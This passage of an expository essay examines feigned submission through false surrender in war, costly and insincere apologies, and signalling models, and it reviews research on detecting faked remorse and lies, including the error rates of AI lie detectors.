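False dominance drew much more aggression than false submission. That makes sense if an exaggerated claim to territory is the greater threat, but it also suggests that the penalty for feigning weakness may be fairly small. Webster, Ligon and Leighton (2018) argue in *Social costs are an underappreciated force for honest signalling in animal aggregations* that biologists have given too little attention to such penalties. Winners may also refuse later submissions from an animal that has cheated them, but this matters only if the two meet again.

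### False surrender in war

A soldier who accepts a surrender has a harder problem than a chameleon whose rival submits, because an enemy with a hidden grenade can kill him before he can punish the deceit. Any punishment then comes from his comrades, who often punish people other than the deceiver.

Suppose fighting on against a trapped group of enemies does the attackers 2 units of harm on average, while accepting a true surrender does them none and accepting a false one does them 10. They should accept surrenders only while fewer than 20% are false. If 1,000 groups sincerely want to surrender, the attackers will accept surrenders until about 250 other groups have feigned it. After that, they do better to refuse everyone, and the 1,000 sincere groups have to fight on, perhaps to the death.

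A group that feigns surrender gets to ambush its enemy, but most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the deception. Well before attackers stop accepting surrenders, they become nervous, keep their distance from captives, and may shoot a man who reaches for a bandage. In the animal experiments, the animal with the false signal received the aggression, but a soldier who survives a false surrender usually directs his suspicion at the next enemy who raises his hands.

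The best argument for the ban on perfidy in Article 37 of Additional Protocol I is that fake surrenders make it more dangerous to spare soldiers who really are surrendering. The Protocol dates from 1977, but the Hague Regulations of 1907 had already forbidden killing or wounding an enemy treacherously. Camouflage, decoys and false information remain lawful. The dummy army of Operation Fortitude and China's concealment of its troops in Korea were both ruses, which misled the enemy about where the danger was but didn't make it riskier to spare a man who had put down his weapon.

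The ban on feigned surrender applies only when the pretence is used to kill, injure or capture an enemy, so a soldier who plays dead and then crawls away has not broken it. A soldier who sincerely surrenders must stop fighting, but he doesn't have to give up his cause or become loyal to his captors. Under the Third Geneva Convention, a prisoner of war may plan to escape, and his captors can impose only disciplinary punishment if they catch him trying. These limits on what a soldier promises make the promise easier to keep, which should reduce the number of false surrenders.

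The Protocol also restricts the soldiers who receive a surrender. Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Soldiers therefore may not punish a false surrender by refusing all later ones. But the law can't change the risk that a surrender is false, and a soldier who believes that half of them are traps will be tempted to shoot first.

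### What one ambush did to later surrenders

On the night of 12 August 1942, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Goettge, an American intelligence officer on Guadalcanal, led about 25 men in search of Japanese who reportedly wanted to surrender. A prisoner had suggested that some of his hungry comrades might give up, and a Marine had reported seeing a white flag. Japanese troops attacked the patrol soon after it landed, and only three men survived.

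Many Marines concluded that the Japanese had used a false surrender to lure the patrol to its death. Eugene Sledge, who later fought at Peleliu and Okinawa, wrote in his memoir *With the Old Breed* (1981) that the patrol's fate was the kind of event that made Marines hate the Japanese. He also recalled stories of Japanese soldiers who played dead and then threw a grenade, or who called for a medic and then stabbed him. He wrote that such stories, together with the attack on Pearl Harbor, made Marines reluctant to take prisoners.

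It is doubtful whether anyone feigned surrender to Goettge. The prisoner may have been telling the truth about other men, and the white flag may have been an ordinary Japanese flag with its red disc hidden in the folds. If so, the Japanese who later tried to surrender suffered partly because of a signal that nobody had sent. Even a real white flag is ambiguous, since under the law of war it signals a request to negotiate, not necessarily surrender.

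John Dower's *War Without Mercy* (1986) cites an American report from 1945 in which 84% of one group of Japanese prisoners said they had expected to be killed or tortured if captured. Men who expect that have little reason to surrender and less to lose by pretending to. False surrenders make their enemies more suspicious, which confirms the fear. They were only one reason so few Japanese soldiers surrendered. The soldiers were also under orders not to surrender, their own propaganda described Allied cruelty, and racial hatred made many Americans unwilling to spare them.

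In the Gulf War, a false surrender had much less effect. The US Defense Department's 1992 report to Congress describes how Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons during the battle of Khafji in January 1991. When a Saudi patrol came forward to accept their surrender, other Iraqis hidden in buildings on both sides of the street opened fire. Yet Coalition forces accepted the surrender of tens of thousands of Iraqis the following month. With so many true surrenders, a few false ones hardly changed the odds that any given surrender was real, and the Coalition was strong enough to take precautions easily.

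### How well the ban works

The number of false surrenders the ban prevents is hard to measure. Most soldiers who surrender would do so sincerely even without a law, because they want to live, and their enemies have their own reasons to accept. Armies also want to protect a practice their own soldiers may need. Trials for feigned surrender are rare, and the threat of prosecution probably adds little deterrence on the battlefield. A soldier whose trick fails is likely to die on the spot, and one whose trick works may leave no witnesses.

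The ban on false surrender is weakest when a commander doesn't want his own troops to surrender. If false surrenders lead the enemy to stop taking prisoners, the commander's troops have to fight to the end. That is terrible for them, but it may be what he wants. The Japanese army in the Pacific came close to this position.

Even there, the damage was not permanent. The historian Niall Ferguson cites a secret American report which found that only the promise of ice cream and three days' leave would persuade troops not to kill surrendering Japanese. American propagandists also changed the wording of the passes they dropped for Japanese soldiers from "I surrender" to "I cease resistance". A soldier who could not bear to say he had surrendered might still be willing to say he had stopped fighting, which was all his captors needed.

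## Insincere apologies and what an apology must cost

A Japanese soldier using the reworded surrender pass had only to stop fighting, but someone apologising usually has to do more. A full apology expresses remorse and admits blame. Someone who says "I'm sorry about your grandmother's illness", an example from the economist Benjamin Ho, expresses sympathy without admitting anything. Someone who mutters "fine, I was wrong" admits blame but shows no remorse. Most people also take a full apology to mean that the offence won't happen again.

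An insincere apology can misrepresent a feeling, an offence or an intention. Suppose an employee sent an angry email about her manager to the whole department. She may say she is sorry when she isn't, claim she sent it to everyone by mistake when she meant to, or promise to drop the quarrel while she drafts a complaint. Only the false promise is feigned submission, because she could tell either of the other lies and have no plans to continue the quarrel.

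The lie about the button still matters to the manager, because someone who harmed him on purpose is more likely to do it again. An apology may be only weak evidence of whether the harm was deliberate. Suppose that 30 of every 100 offences are deliberate, and that offenders apologise after 40% of accidents and 30% of deliberate offences. An apology should then lower a victim's estimate of the chance that the offence was deliberate from 30% to 24%, and silence should raise it to 33%.

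### A price that a quick exploiter won't pay

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, ask what would stop deliberate offenders from apologising. In their model, an offender has gained $b_e$ by wronging the victim. Only she knows whether she did it by accident and wants to keep the relationship, or is an exploiter who would like to do it again. Each round of cooperation is worth $b_c$ to her, and the expected number of future rounds is $w/(1-w)$.

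If a sincere offender pays $a$ to apologise and the victim believes her, she ends up with

$$b_e-a+b_c\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

If the victim doesn't believe her, he ends the relationship and she has only $b_e$. So she should pay as long as $a$ is less than the value of future cooperation. An exploiter wants only one more quick gain, so she won't pay more than $b_e$. The apology separates them when

$$b_e<a<b_c\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

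Suppose an exploitation is worth 4, a round of cooperation is worth 2, and $w$ is 0.8. The offender can then expect four more rounds, worth 8 in total, so the apology must cost between 4 and 8. If it costs 5, a sincere offender gains 3 by apologising and an exploiter loses 1.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe's condition can hold even though they assume that $b_e$ is larger than $b_c$, because $b_c$ is the value of a single round and the condition compares one exploitation with all the future rounds together. Here one exploitation is worth 4, a single round 2, and all the future rounds 8. If $w$ were 0.6, the offender could expect only 1.5 more rounds, worth 3, and no apology cost would work. With these payoffs, the chance of meeting again has to be above two-thirds, so a manager can't rely on this method with an employee who is about to leave.

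### Why a patient deceiver will pay

This model defines the exploiter as impatient, but a deceiver can also be patient. An employee who is waiting to file a complaint, for example, needs the relationship to last until she is ready, so she too will make a costly apology to preserve it. The table shows what each kind of offender gains by apologising if the patient deceiver's plan is worth 7.

| Price of the apology | Sincere offender | Quick exploiter | Patient deceiver |
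|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −1 | −5 | −2 |

If the manager demands 5, the patient deceiver apologises along with the sincere offender. The manager can deter the deceiver by demanding 7.5, but this takes almost everything the sincere offender hoped to keep. If the deceiver's plan were worth more than 8, any demand high enough to deter the deceiver would also deter the sincere offender. To King Goujian, treasure and menial service were a small sacrifice for the chance to recover and destroy Wu.

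A high cost can even give the manager false confidence, because it deters the less dangerous deceivers and leaves the worst. Suppose that of 100 people who would apologise if it cost nothing, 70 are sincere, 20 want a quick gain and 10 are patient deceivers. If an apology costs 5, the 20 drop out, and the share of false apologies falls from 30% to 12.5%. A manager who relaxes when the share is below 20% would now relax. But that limit assumes that relaxing in front of a feigner would do him four times the harm of watching someone sincere. If relaxing in front of a patient deceiver would do him ten times the harm of watching someone sincere, the right limit is about 9%, and he should keep watching.

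The cost of an apology separates patient deceivers from sincere employees only if it is higher for people who keep the plan, as with the manager's demand for the notes. If handing over the notes costs anyone 2 and also reduces the plan's value from 7 to 1, a deceiver who complies loses 1. A sincere employee still gains 6, more than she gains when the cost is 5.

Research also suggests that making a sacrifice to apologise is an ambiguous sign of sincerity. Ohtsubo and Yagi (2015), in *Relationship Value Promotes Costly Apology-Making*, asked 529 Japanese students to imagine that they had wronged a real friend. The students rated how much the friend helped them towards goals such as good grades or a job, then said how willing they would be to cancel a concert, a shift at work or other plans to apologise at once. They were willing to give up more for a more useful friend, even after accounting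 for how close the friendship was. A second study, of 311 students, found the same for buying the friend lunch or a gift. Usefulness made no detectable difference to whether students would simply say sorry.

Two more studies asked people about real offences they had committed. One found the same link between usefulness and compensation, but the other did not directly confirm it. Ohtsubo and Yagi take the results as evidence that people make costly apologies to keep valuable relationships. But a manager is also useful to an employee who needs access to his files until her complaint is ready. A costly apology from her would show that she wants something from the relationship, but that could be access to the files.

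Some offenders apologise only when they have to. Several of the students who imagined betraying a friend's secret wrote, unprompted, that they would wait to apologise until the friend found out.

### Whether people believe a costly apology

Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested whether victims treat costly apologies as more sincere. In two experiments, 60 and then 77 students read about a friend who had wronged them. In a third, 42 students believed that a partner in another room had divided 1,000 yen and given them only 200. Students rated the apology's sincerity from 1 to 5.

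| Offence | What the costly apology involved | Free apology | Costly apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend keeps a borrowed electronic dictionary | Buying the victim lunch | 2.27 | 3.23 |
| Friend causes trouble, in three different stories | Cancelling a flight or a shift, or going to an early class, to apologise | 3.17 | 4.00 |
| Partner keeps 800 of 1,000 yen | Paying 500 yen to send the message | 2.81 | 4.05 |

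A free lunch might make a victim think better of a friend just because of the lunch. In the other two experiments, the victim got nothing from the sacrifice. In one of them, the 500 yen went to the experimenter, and it was more than the 300 yen the partner had gained over an even split. Both groups read the same message, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Seven of the 21 students who received the free apology sent a complaint, compared with one of the 21 who received the costly apology, and that student had written that the partner wouldn't really pay.

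The sacrifice apparently has to be deliberate. In a follow-up study, an offender who waited an hour outside the victim's workplace to apologise scored 4.67 for sincerity. One who apologised without sacrificing anything and was then stuck at a station for an hour because of a train accident scored 3.41, no better than an offender who had suffered nothing. So victims were not just pleased to see the offender suffer. Ohtsubo and Yagi report that later experiments found the effect of a costly apology in seven countries.

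These experiments measure whether people believe an apology, not whether it is sincere. In the money game, the partner did not exist and the experimenters had written the apology, so the students who didn't complain had trusted a costly apology that was entirely false. This suggests that someone who feigns submission can get her opponent to believe her by making a costly apology.

Reparation can also change how people see the original offence. In three studies, *Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) asked 300 people to read about powerful or famous people who had committed acts of prejudice. In one story, a musician underpays the only technician of colour on her staff. Depending on the version, she then only apologises, only makes up the lost wages and corrects his pay, does both, or does neither.

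The first study's results imply that an apology alone raised readers' ratings of the response by about 1.3 points and reparation alone by about 1.7. When the offender had already offered reparation, an apology added only about 0.45, and in some comparisons across the three studies it added nothing. Reparation also led readers in the first study to judge the harm as slightly less severe and less intentional, while apology had no detectable effect on either judgement. An offender who acted on purpose might therefore get some of the benefit of a false excuse by paying compensation instead of lying. But the readers were judging invented offences against other people, and real victims may be harder to win over.

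### Whether a free apology can be honest

Ohtsubo and Watanabe's condition suggests that an apology that requires no sacrifice should not persuade anyone who suspects an exploiter. In other models, such signals can be honest. Joan Silk and colleagues developed one in 2000 to explain the calls that female monkeys use to show they are peaceful. In their model, a monkey believes another's calls until one proves false, then never believes her again. With the payoffs used above, a liar would gain 4 and lose future cooperation worth 8, so she does better to be honest.

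Ohtsubo and Watanabe reply that Silk's monkeys are peaceful at some times and hostile at others, so each of them wants others to believe her in future. An exploiter who cares only about a quick gain has no need for that trust. The monkeys also signal before anyone has done any harm, when both sides have more to gain from coordinating. So the disagreement is partly about what kind of sender the victim faces. An employee who wants to work with her manager for ten years has reason to protect her credibility, unlike one who will resign as soon as she has filed her complaint.

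Ho argues that words can burden the speaker later even when they are easy to say. A victim may forgive a first offence on condition that the offender meets a higher standard afterwards. Suppose the victim values the offender's later treatment of her at the following amounts.

| | Behaves well afterwards | Offends again |
|---|---|---|
| Apologised | 6 | 0 |
| Did not apologise | 4 | 3 |

An offender with a 90% chance of behaving well expects a payoff of 5.4 if she apologises and 3.9 if she doesn't. An offender with a 30% chance expects 1.8 if she apologises and 3.3 if she doesn't. So only the more reliable offender apologises, and the victim can believe the apology.

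The victim may not keep to this arrangement, because an apology that has convinced him of the offender's good intentions also gives him a reason to excuse her next offence as bad luck. Ohtsubo and Watanabe add, following Thomas Schelling, that a victim who lets an offence go while threatening to punish the next one has just shown that he is reluctant to punish. The arrangement also fails against a patient deceiver, who can accept a higher standard and behave perfectly for as long as she needs the manager's trust, then carry out her plan.

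Laboratory results on free apologies are mixed. In Ho's experiment, published in 2012, students played an investment game that depended on trust and could apologise when an investment failed. Ho reports that apologies were more common in long relationships and early in relationships, as his theory predicts. According to Ohtsubo and Watanabe, free apologies helped in Ho's game, and raising their price made no significant difference. They contrast this with experiments by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, who found that free apologies did little to restore trust, and by William Bottom and colleagues, who found that free apologies helped a little but costly ones helped more.

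American law provides evidence from outside the laboratory. By Ho's count, 36 states had passed laws that prevent patients from using a doctor's apology against the doctor in court. These laws make apologising less risky, so by a simple signalling argument they should also make apologies less convincing. But Ho and Elaine Liu found that the laws reduced the number of malpractice claims by 16–18% and led to settlements 19–20% sooner. One explanation that fits the costly-apology model is that the risk of a lawsuit had been high enough to silence even sincere doctors, and the laws let them apologise.

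When apologising requires no sacrifice, how much an apology reveals can also depend on who makes it. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, found that AI language models differed widely in a cooperation game. After apologising for exploiting a partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 99% of the time and Mistral Large 3 only about 48%.

### Late rides and bad reviews

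The largest experiment on apologies took place at the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.5 million riders who had arrived much later than the app estimated, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the trip, each rider received an apology by email, a $5 coupon, both, or nothing. Some apologies were basic, some admitted fault, and some promised to work on giving reliable arrival times. The researchers then tracked each rider's spending for 84 days.

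Apologies without a coupon did little to raise spending. Riders who received the basic apology with a coupon spent about 1.5% more over the next week than riders who received nothing, even after subtracting the coupon's value. A coupon without an apology did equally well. Riders who received the promise without a coupon spent about 1.6% less over 56 days, so the promise seems to have done harm. In a summary on VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers report that the promises had done worst by the end of the experiment, even with a coupon. However, the shortfall for promises with a coupon was small enough to be due to chance.

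Apologies became less useful when Uber repeated them. Some riders had a second or third late trip, and each time the researchers sent a further apology to a random half of them. A second apology with a coupon had no detectable effect on spending. A third reduced spending, compared with riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies with coupons. Halperin and colleagues explain this with Ho's idea that an apology is a promise. A customer who accepts one expects better service, so another late trip does more damage than it would have without the apology. By the same logic, if the manager catches the employee plotting after she has apologised, he may treat her more harshly than if she had never apologised.

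The experiment is weaker evidence against verbal apologies than it looks, because riders opened only about 30% of the emails. A coupon is also a discount, so it might increase spending whether or not it convinces anyone that the company is sorry. In another Uber experiment, $5 coupons sent at random times worked less well, though the comparison is imperfect because those coupons had different terms. But the rival company Via also found that $5 increased spending after a bad ride and not at random times, which suggests that customers see the money as a response to the offence.

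*The Power of Apology* (Abeler, Calaki and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment on the German eBay site that seems to contradict these results. To get bad or neutral reviews withdrawn, a firm sent 632 dissatisfied customers either an apology or an offer of money. Of those who received the apology, 44.8% withdrew their reviews, compared with 19.3% of those offered €2.50 and 22.9% of those offered €5. The apology was free, came from a large firm with an obvious motive, blamed the manufacturer for the late delivery, and was not a full apology by the definition used here.

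Halperin and colleagues suggest that the money may have looked like a bribe, because the firm offered it in return for a withdrawal. The apology email also explained what had gone wrong and asked politely for help, while the emails offering money did neither. Every customer received either an apology or an offer of money, so nobody knows how many would have withdrawn their reviews if the firm had simply asked.

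The eBay customers could also accept the apology without believing it, because they lost almost nothing by withdrawing a review. Similarly, in another version of Ohtsubo and Watanabe's stories, the friend could not have known that he or she was causing harm. Students still rated the costly apology as more sincere than the free one, at 4.20 against 3.70, but they were about equally willing to forgive after either. So a free apology may be enough when the victim has little to lose by accepting it. A manager who could lose his job needs better evidence than a customer deciding whether to delete a review.

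### Guilt that is hard to fake

If people could reliably see guilt in one another, victims would not need to demand a sacrifice from anyone who apologises. But guilt seems to put people at a disadvantage, because it makes them admit offences, accept punishment and compensate their victims. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor use an evolutionary model to ask when guilt would still benefit the person who feels it.

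The players in their model repeat a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round there is a 95% chance of another, so a pair plays 20 rounds on average. Players also make the wrong move by accident 1% of the time.

One such accident can ruin a good relationship for "grim trigger" players, who cooperate until a partner defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Guilt-prone players avoid this by apologising after a slip and forgiving partners who apologise. Players can also recover from a slip with other strategies, such as contrite tit-for-tat, in which they accept a round of retaliation for their own mistake. But players who forgive are vulnerable to fakers, who defect and apologise every time.

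If every fake apology worked, then, ignoring accidents, a faker would get 3 minus whatever she gave up to apologize in each round, while guilt-prone players who met each other would get 2. An apology would have to make her give up more than 1 for faking to be worse. If some fake apologies fail, a smaller loss is enough, because a faker whose partner stops believing her gets only 1 in each remaining round. A faker who succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting away with it 20 times in a row. At a 90% success rate, the chance is 12%.

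Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated 10,000 populations for each combination of an apology's cost and the success rate of fake apologies. Each population started with a random mix of strategies, and the more successful ones then spread. Guilt-prone players took over most often at a cost of 0.4 when fake apologies worked 95% of the time, and at a cost of 0.2 when they worked 90% of the time. At the lower success rates the researchers tried, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve.

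Demanding more from everyone who apologises can make guilt less likely to evolve, because people who feel guilty have to meet the demand too. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) makes the same point about these models, in which demands high enough to guarantee honest apologies also directly harm the people who feel guilty. Demanding more only from fakers avoids this problem, and in the simulations it always made guilt more likely to evolve. Rosenstock and O'Connor suggest that this could happen in real groups if people demand more from apologisers who don't seem genuine.

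The model shows when guilt could be useful, but not how it evolved. It also assumes that the players who apologise are the ones who forgive, without explaining how the two habits came to go together. Its fakers are as impatient as Ohtsubo and Watanabe's exploiter, because they defect again in the round after they apologise. A deceiver who cooperated for 15 rounds before defecting would rarely have to bear the cost of an apology, and would look guilt-prone until then.

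Even when fakers are impatient, how much someone should have to give up to apologise depends on how well people can recognise guilt. Guilt may be hard to recognise because, unlike some other emotions, it has no standard facial expression or posture.

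## Telling felt remorse from performed remorse

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that some emotions are reliable signs of what a person will do, because they are hard to fake. Rosenstock and O'Connor draw on this idea when they assume that fake apologies sometimes fail.

### How an emotion could vouch for an intention

Frank starts with deals that would benefit both sides but could be profitably broken by either. Suppose two people want to open a shop together, and each could steal from the till without the other noticing. If both care only about money, both will steal, so neither should invest.

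Frank then supposes that emotions change what people do. Someone who would feel terrible about stealing leaves the money alone even when nobody is watching. This helps her find a partner only if other people can tell that she is that kind of person and a thief can't easily imitate her. If all of this holds, people who feel guilt get into good partnerships, which may gain them more than they lose by never stealing. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush can embarrass someone by exposing a lie, but people have more reason to trust a known blusher. Few people can blush on purpose, so a blush is informative even though it takes almost no effort.

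Each step of the argument can fail. Guilt may be real but too weak to prevent deception, as when an employee would feel 3 units of guilt about deceiving her manager but expects to gain 7 from her complaint. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) reject the game theory behind Frank's thesis and ask how much of the thesis holds without it.

The most familiar objection is that a trusted sign rewards anyone who learns to imitate it. If managers relax when they see tears, employees who can cry at will have the most to gain. Frank's answer, as Collins summarises it in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, is that people would have stopped relying on emotions that anyone could copy, so the ones they still rely on must be hard to copy. But a sign can remain useful while some people fake it, so this shows only that fakers are not too common.

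Frank's book explains how cheats and honest people could coexist, with an example along these lines. Two honest partners get 4 each and two cheats get 2 each. A cheat with an honest partner gets 6 and leaves the partner with 0. Honest people can give up 1 to inspect potential partners closely enough to avoid cheats, which leaves them with 3. If they don't inspect anyone and a share $h$ of the population is honest, they get $4h$ on average. Inspection is therefore worthwhile only when

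$$4h<3,$$

which means when fewer than 75% of people are honest. Below that level, honest people inspect one another and cheats have to pair up with cheats, so honesty spreads. Above it, honest people stop looking, and cheating spreads. The population settles at three honest people for every cheat.

The example assumes that careful inspection works, but cheats may get better at passing it. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes a possible evolutionary arms race between reading other people's minds and manipulating them, which could end in a standoff or an advantage for one side. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers*, suggest that such a race could produce frequent cooperation and rare exploitation. They also cite a model in which guilt cannot keep out people who always cheat, even when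 others can partly predict who will cheat.

Experiments on facial expressions give Frank's last step mixed support. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which players talked before choosing. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not their smiles tightened the muscle around the eyes, a tightening that psychologists often treat as a mark of real pleasure.

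In another of their experiments, players divided a dollar after watching a short video of the person who could reject their offer. She was an actress trained to look angry or neutral. When she demanded at least 70%, players offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, which was believable anyway, her expression made no difference. Her angry expression made the threat more convincing even though it was scripted, so a face can persuade people without any intention behind it.

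### Real remorse with a retained plan

Even a manager who can recognise real remorse may misjudge what the employee will do. She can regret one thing and plan another.

| | Has dropped the complaint | Still plans to file it |
|---|---|---|
| Feels remorse | Regrets her angry email and wants to make peace | Regrets her email but thinks he must answer for his bullying |
| Feels no remorse | Thinks he is a bully but needs the job | Thinks he is a bully and cries on purpose |

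Suppose that 40 of 70 sincere submitters feel remorse, and so do 10 of 30 feigners. A manager who could detect remorse perfectly would find 50 remorseful people, 10 of whom (20%) were feigning submission. If he distrusted the 50 without remorse, he would be right about 20 of them but wrong about the other 30, who had sincerely dropped their plans.

Fear is even harder to interpret. An employee's hands may shake because she is afraid her employer will discover her draft, or because she has given up and is afraid he will dismiss her anyway.

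### What false remorse looks like

Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues carried out the first study of how real and false remorse differ. According to Medical Xpress' *Crocodile tears don't fool us all* (2011), 31 Canadian undergraduates told true stories on video about wrongs they had done, with either genuine or fabricated remorse. The researchers coded the emotions in nearly 300,000 frames. They classed happiness as positive; sadness, fear, anger, contempt and disgust as negative; and surprise or no emotion as neutral.

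Students who felt remorse usually passed through a neutral expression when they switched between positive and negative emotions. Students who were faking switched directly more often, showed a wider range of emotions and hesitated more when they spoke. UBC Okanagan News quotes ten Brinke as saying that fakers were also more likely to show anger and contempt.

All the frames came from 31 people, so the study is smaller than the number of frames suggests. The students were not facing prison or dismissal, and someone with more at stake might rehearse more or be more nervous. The results are averages, so they don't show how often an observer relying on these signs would be right about one person. The researchers compared the students' feelings but not their plans, and a student who faked remorse for an old wrong may have had no wish to repeat it.

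In *Cry Me a River*, ten Brinke and Porter (2012) studied people with much more to lose. They analysed videos of 78 people who had publicly pleaded for a missing relative's return or for information about the relative's murder. Courts later convicted 35 of them of involvement in the death. In 52 of the videos, the speaker appealed directly to the missing person, the abductor or the public, and half of these speakers were killers.

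| During the direct appeal | 26 genuine speakers | 26 killers |
|---|---|---|
| Showed surprise in the upper face | 5 | 15 |
| Showed happiness in the lower face, such as a smirk | 6 | 13 |
| Average number of words | 48 | 22 |
| Share of tentative words, such as "maybe" | 5% | 14% |

The surprised expression was probably a failed attempt at sadness. A grieving person raises only the inner ends of the eyebrows, which is hard to do on purpose. Someone who raises the whole brow instead looks surprised.

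A formula combining these four signs correctly classified 24 of the 26 genuine speakers and 23 of the 26 killers, or 90% overall. But ten Brinke and Porter had fitted the formula to the same 52 appeals, so it would probably do worse on new ones, and they call for further tests. They also report that a day of training raised a group of psychologists' accuracy from 46% to 81%, but that test also used videos of the same speakers from whom the signs were drawn.

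The two groups also differed in their relationship to the missing person. Twenty of the 35 killers were pleading for a spouse or partner, compared with one of the 43 genuine speakers, most of whom were pleading for a child or parent. Some apparent signs of lying may therefore be differences in how people talk about a missing partner and a missing child.

Several signs from the remorse study did not reappear. The killers hesitated no more than the genuine speakers, and almost nobody in either group showed contempt. Eleven genuine speakers and six killers showed anger in the upper face, so an observer who took anger as a sign of faking would have suspected more innocent people than guilty ones. Microexpressions, which last less than a fifth of a second and many people believe expose liars, were rare in both groups and about equally frequent.

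Real distress may also fail to show. Over the whole plea, 19 of the 43 genuine speakers showed no sadness in the upper face.

### Whether people recognise false tears

Van Roeyen, Riem and colleagues (2020), in *The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image*, tested how well people can tell real tears from false ones without frame-by-frame analysis. They showed 202 people eight silent clips, each two to seven seconds long, four of actors crying and four of people who were really crying. Viewers judged 57% of the clips correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 62% of the real tears but only 52% of the false ones.

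Viewers then rated each person from 1 to 100.

| Average rating | Really crying | Acting | Viewer thought the tears were real | Viewer thought the tears were fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 45 | 40 | 58 | 24 |
| Manipulative | 34 | 38 | 24 | 51 |
| Competent | 38 | 40 | 44 | 34 |

Viewers thought fake criers insincere and less competent, and were less willing to have them as friends or colleagues. These judgements depended far more on whether the viewer believed the tears than on whether the tears were real. A manager who mistakes an employee's sincere tears for fake ones can therefore think less of her in the same ways.

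The clips were short and silent, so people might do better in conversation, but they might also do worse against a skilled performer. In deep acting, a person recalls a painful memory to feel the emotion again. The employee could think about her father's funeral while she apologises for her email. A manager who concluded from her tears that she was upset would be right, but she would not be upset about the email.

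Tears help an apology whether they are real or fake. Krivan and Thomas (2020), in *A Call for the Empirical Investigation of Tear Stimuli*, cite research in which tearful apologies seemed more remorseful, and note that most experiments on crying have used posed faces with eyedrops or digital tears. In one of these, viewers found an actress's expressions no less authentic when her tears came from eyedrops. People can often tell posed sadness from real sadness, but researchers have done much less to test whether they can when the face is tearful.

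### Predicting what someone will do

A manager doesn't need to read the employee's feelings accurately if he can predict her behaviour. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined six studies in which people talked for 10 to 30 minutes and then guessed whether their partners would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone knew the game was coming, so people who meant to cheat had a reason to seem trustworthy.

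The guesses were better than chance. The odds that a player would predict cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for partners who then cooperated as for partners who cheated. At that ratio, players who expected 80% of the cooperators to cooperate would also have expected it of about 65% of the cheats. This modestly supports Frank's claim that people can recognise an honest partner. But the results varied widely, and one of the six studies found no ability at all. Manson and colleagues found none either, in an experiment where strangers chatted without knowing that a game would follow.

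The players had to hide their intentions only for a short conversation, but an employee may have to hide hers for months. This gives the manager more chances to notice something, but it also gives the employee more practice at hiding it.

The best-known estimate of how well people detect lies comes from a 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, who combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. On average, people judged 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

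Experience and talent seem to make little difference to how well people detect lies. Van Roeyen and colleagues cite a study in which police officers watched televised pleas by relatives, some of whom were murderers, and judged only half of the pleas correctly. They also cite a review which concluded that people differ in how believably they lie but not in how well they detect lies. So a manager who prides himself on reading people is probably no better at it than his colleagues, but some of his employees may be much better liars than others.

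One explanation is that judges look for the wrong signs, such as avoiding eye contact. In a 2011 review, Hartwig and Bond argued that the main problem is that liars and honest people behave so similarly. If they are right, teaching managers to ignore popular myths would help only slightly.

### What a suspicion is worth

Suppose a manager hears 1,000 apologies, 100 of them false, and judges them as accurately as the average person in Bond and DePaulo's review.

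| | He thinks it is false | He thinks it is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false apologies | 47 | 53 |
| 900 sincere apologies | 351 | 549 |

Of the 398 people he suspects, 47 (about 12%) are feigning, compared with 10% of the whole group and about 9% of the people he believes. If he punished everyone he suspected, he would punish about seven sincere people for every feigner and still miss more than half of the feigners.

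His impressions would rarely affect what he should do. If he should relax whenever the chance that someone is feigning is below 20%, he should relax with everyone here, including the people he suspects. If 30% of apologies were false, he should stay on guard even with the people he believes, since 27% of them would be feigning. His impression of an apology would change his decision only if the base rate of false apologies were between about 17% and 22%.

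A better method would help more, but a large share of the people it flagged would still be sincere. If ten Brinke and Porter's formula kept its full accuracy in a new group where 10% of people were lying, only 56% of those it flagged would be liars. It seems more reliable in the original sample because half of the speakers were killers.

### Automated lie detectors

Software can combine more signs than a person can, but it may rely on patterns that hold only in its training data. In 2023, Riccardo Loconte and colleagues trained a language model on three sets of true and false statements, about opinions, memories and plans. It classified nearly 80% of new statements correctly when its training included statements of the same kind. When they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, it did little better than chance. A company that trained a detector on false holiday stories would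 need to test it on apologies before using it to judge them.

A detector can also catch most lies and still be almost useless, if it calls most truthful people liars too. In experiments published in 2025, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine tested general-purpose AI models as lie detectors. In one set of interrogations, the AI correctly identified about 86% of lies but only about 20% of truths. If 10% of people who submitted were feigning, only about 11% of those this detector accused would be feigning.

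Newer, more capable models may do better. A manager considering one needs to know how often it wrongly flags honest people as deceptive, and whether its makers measured this on people and situations like those he deals with.

### Remorse in court

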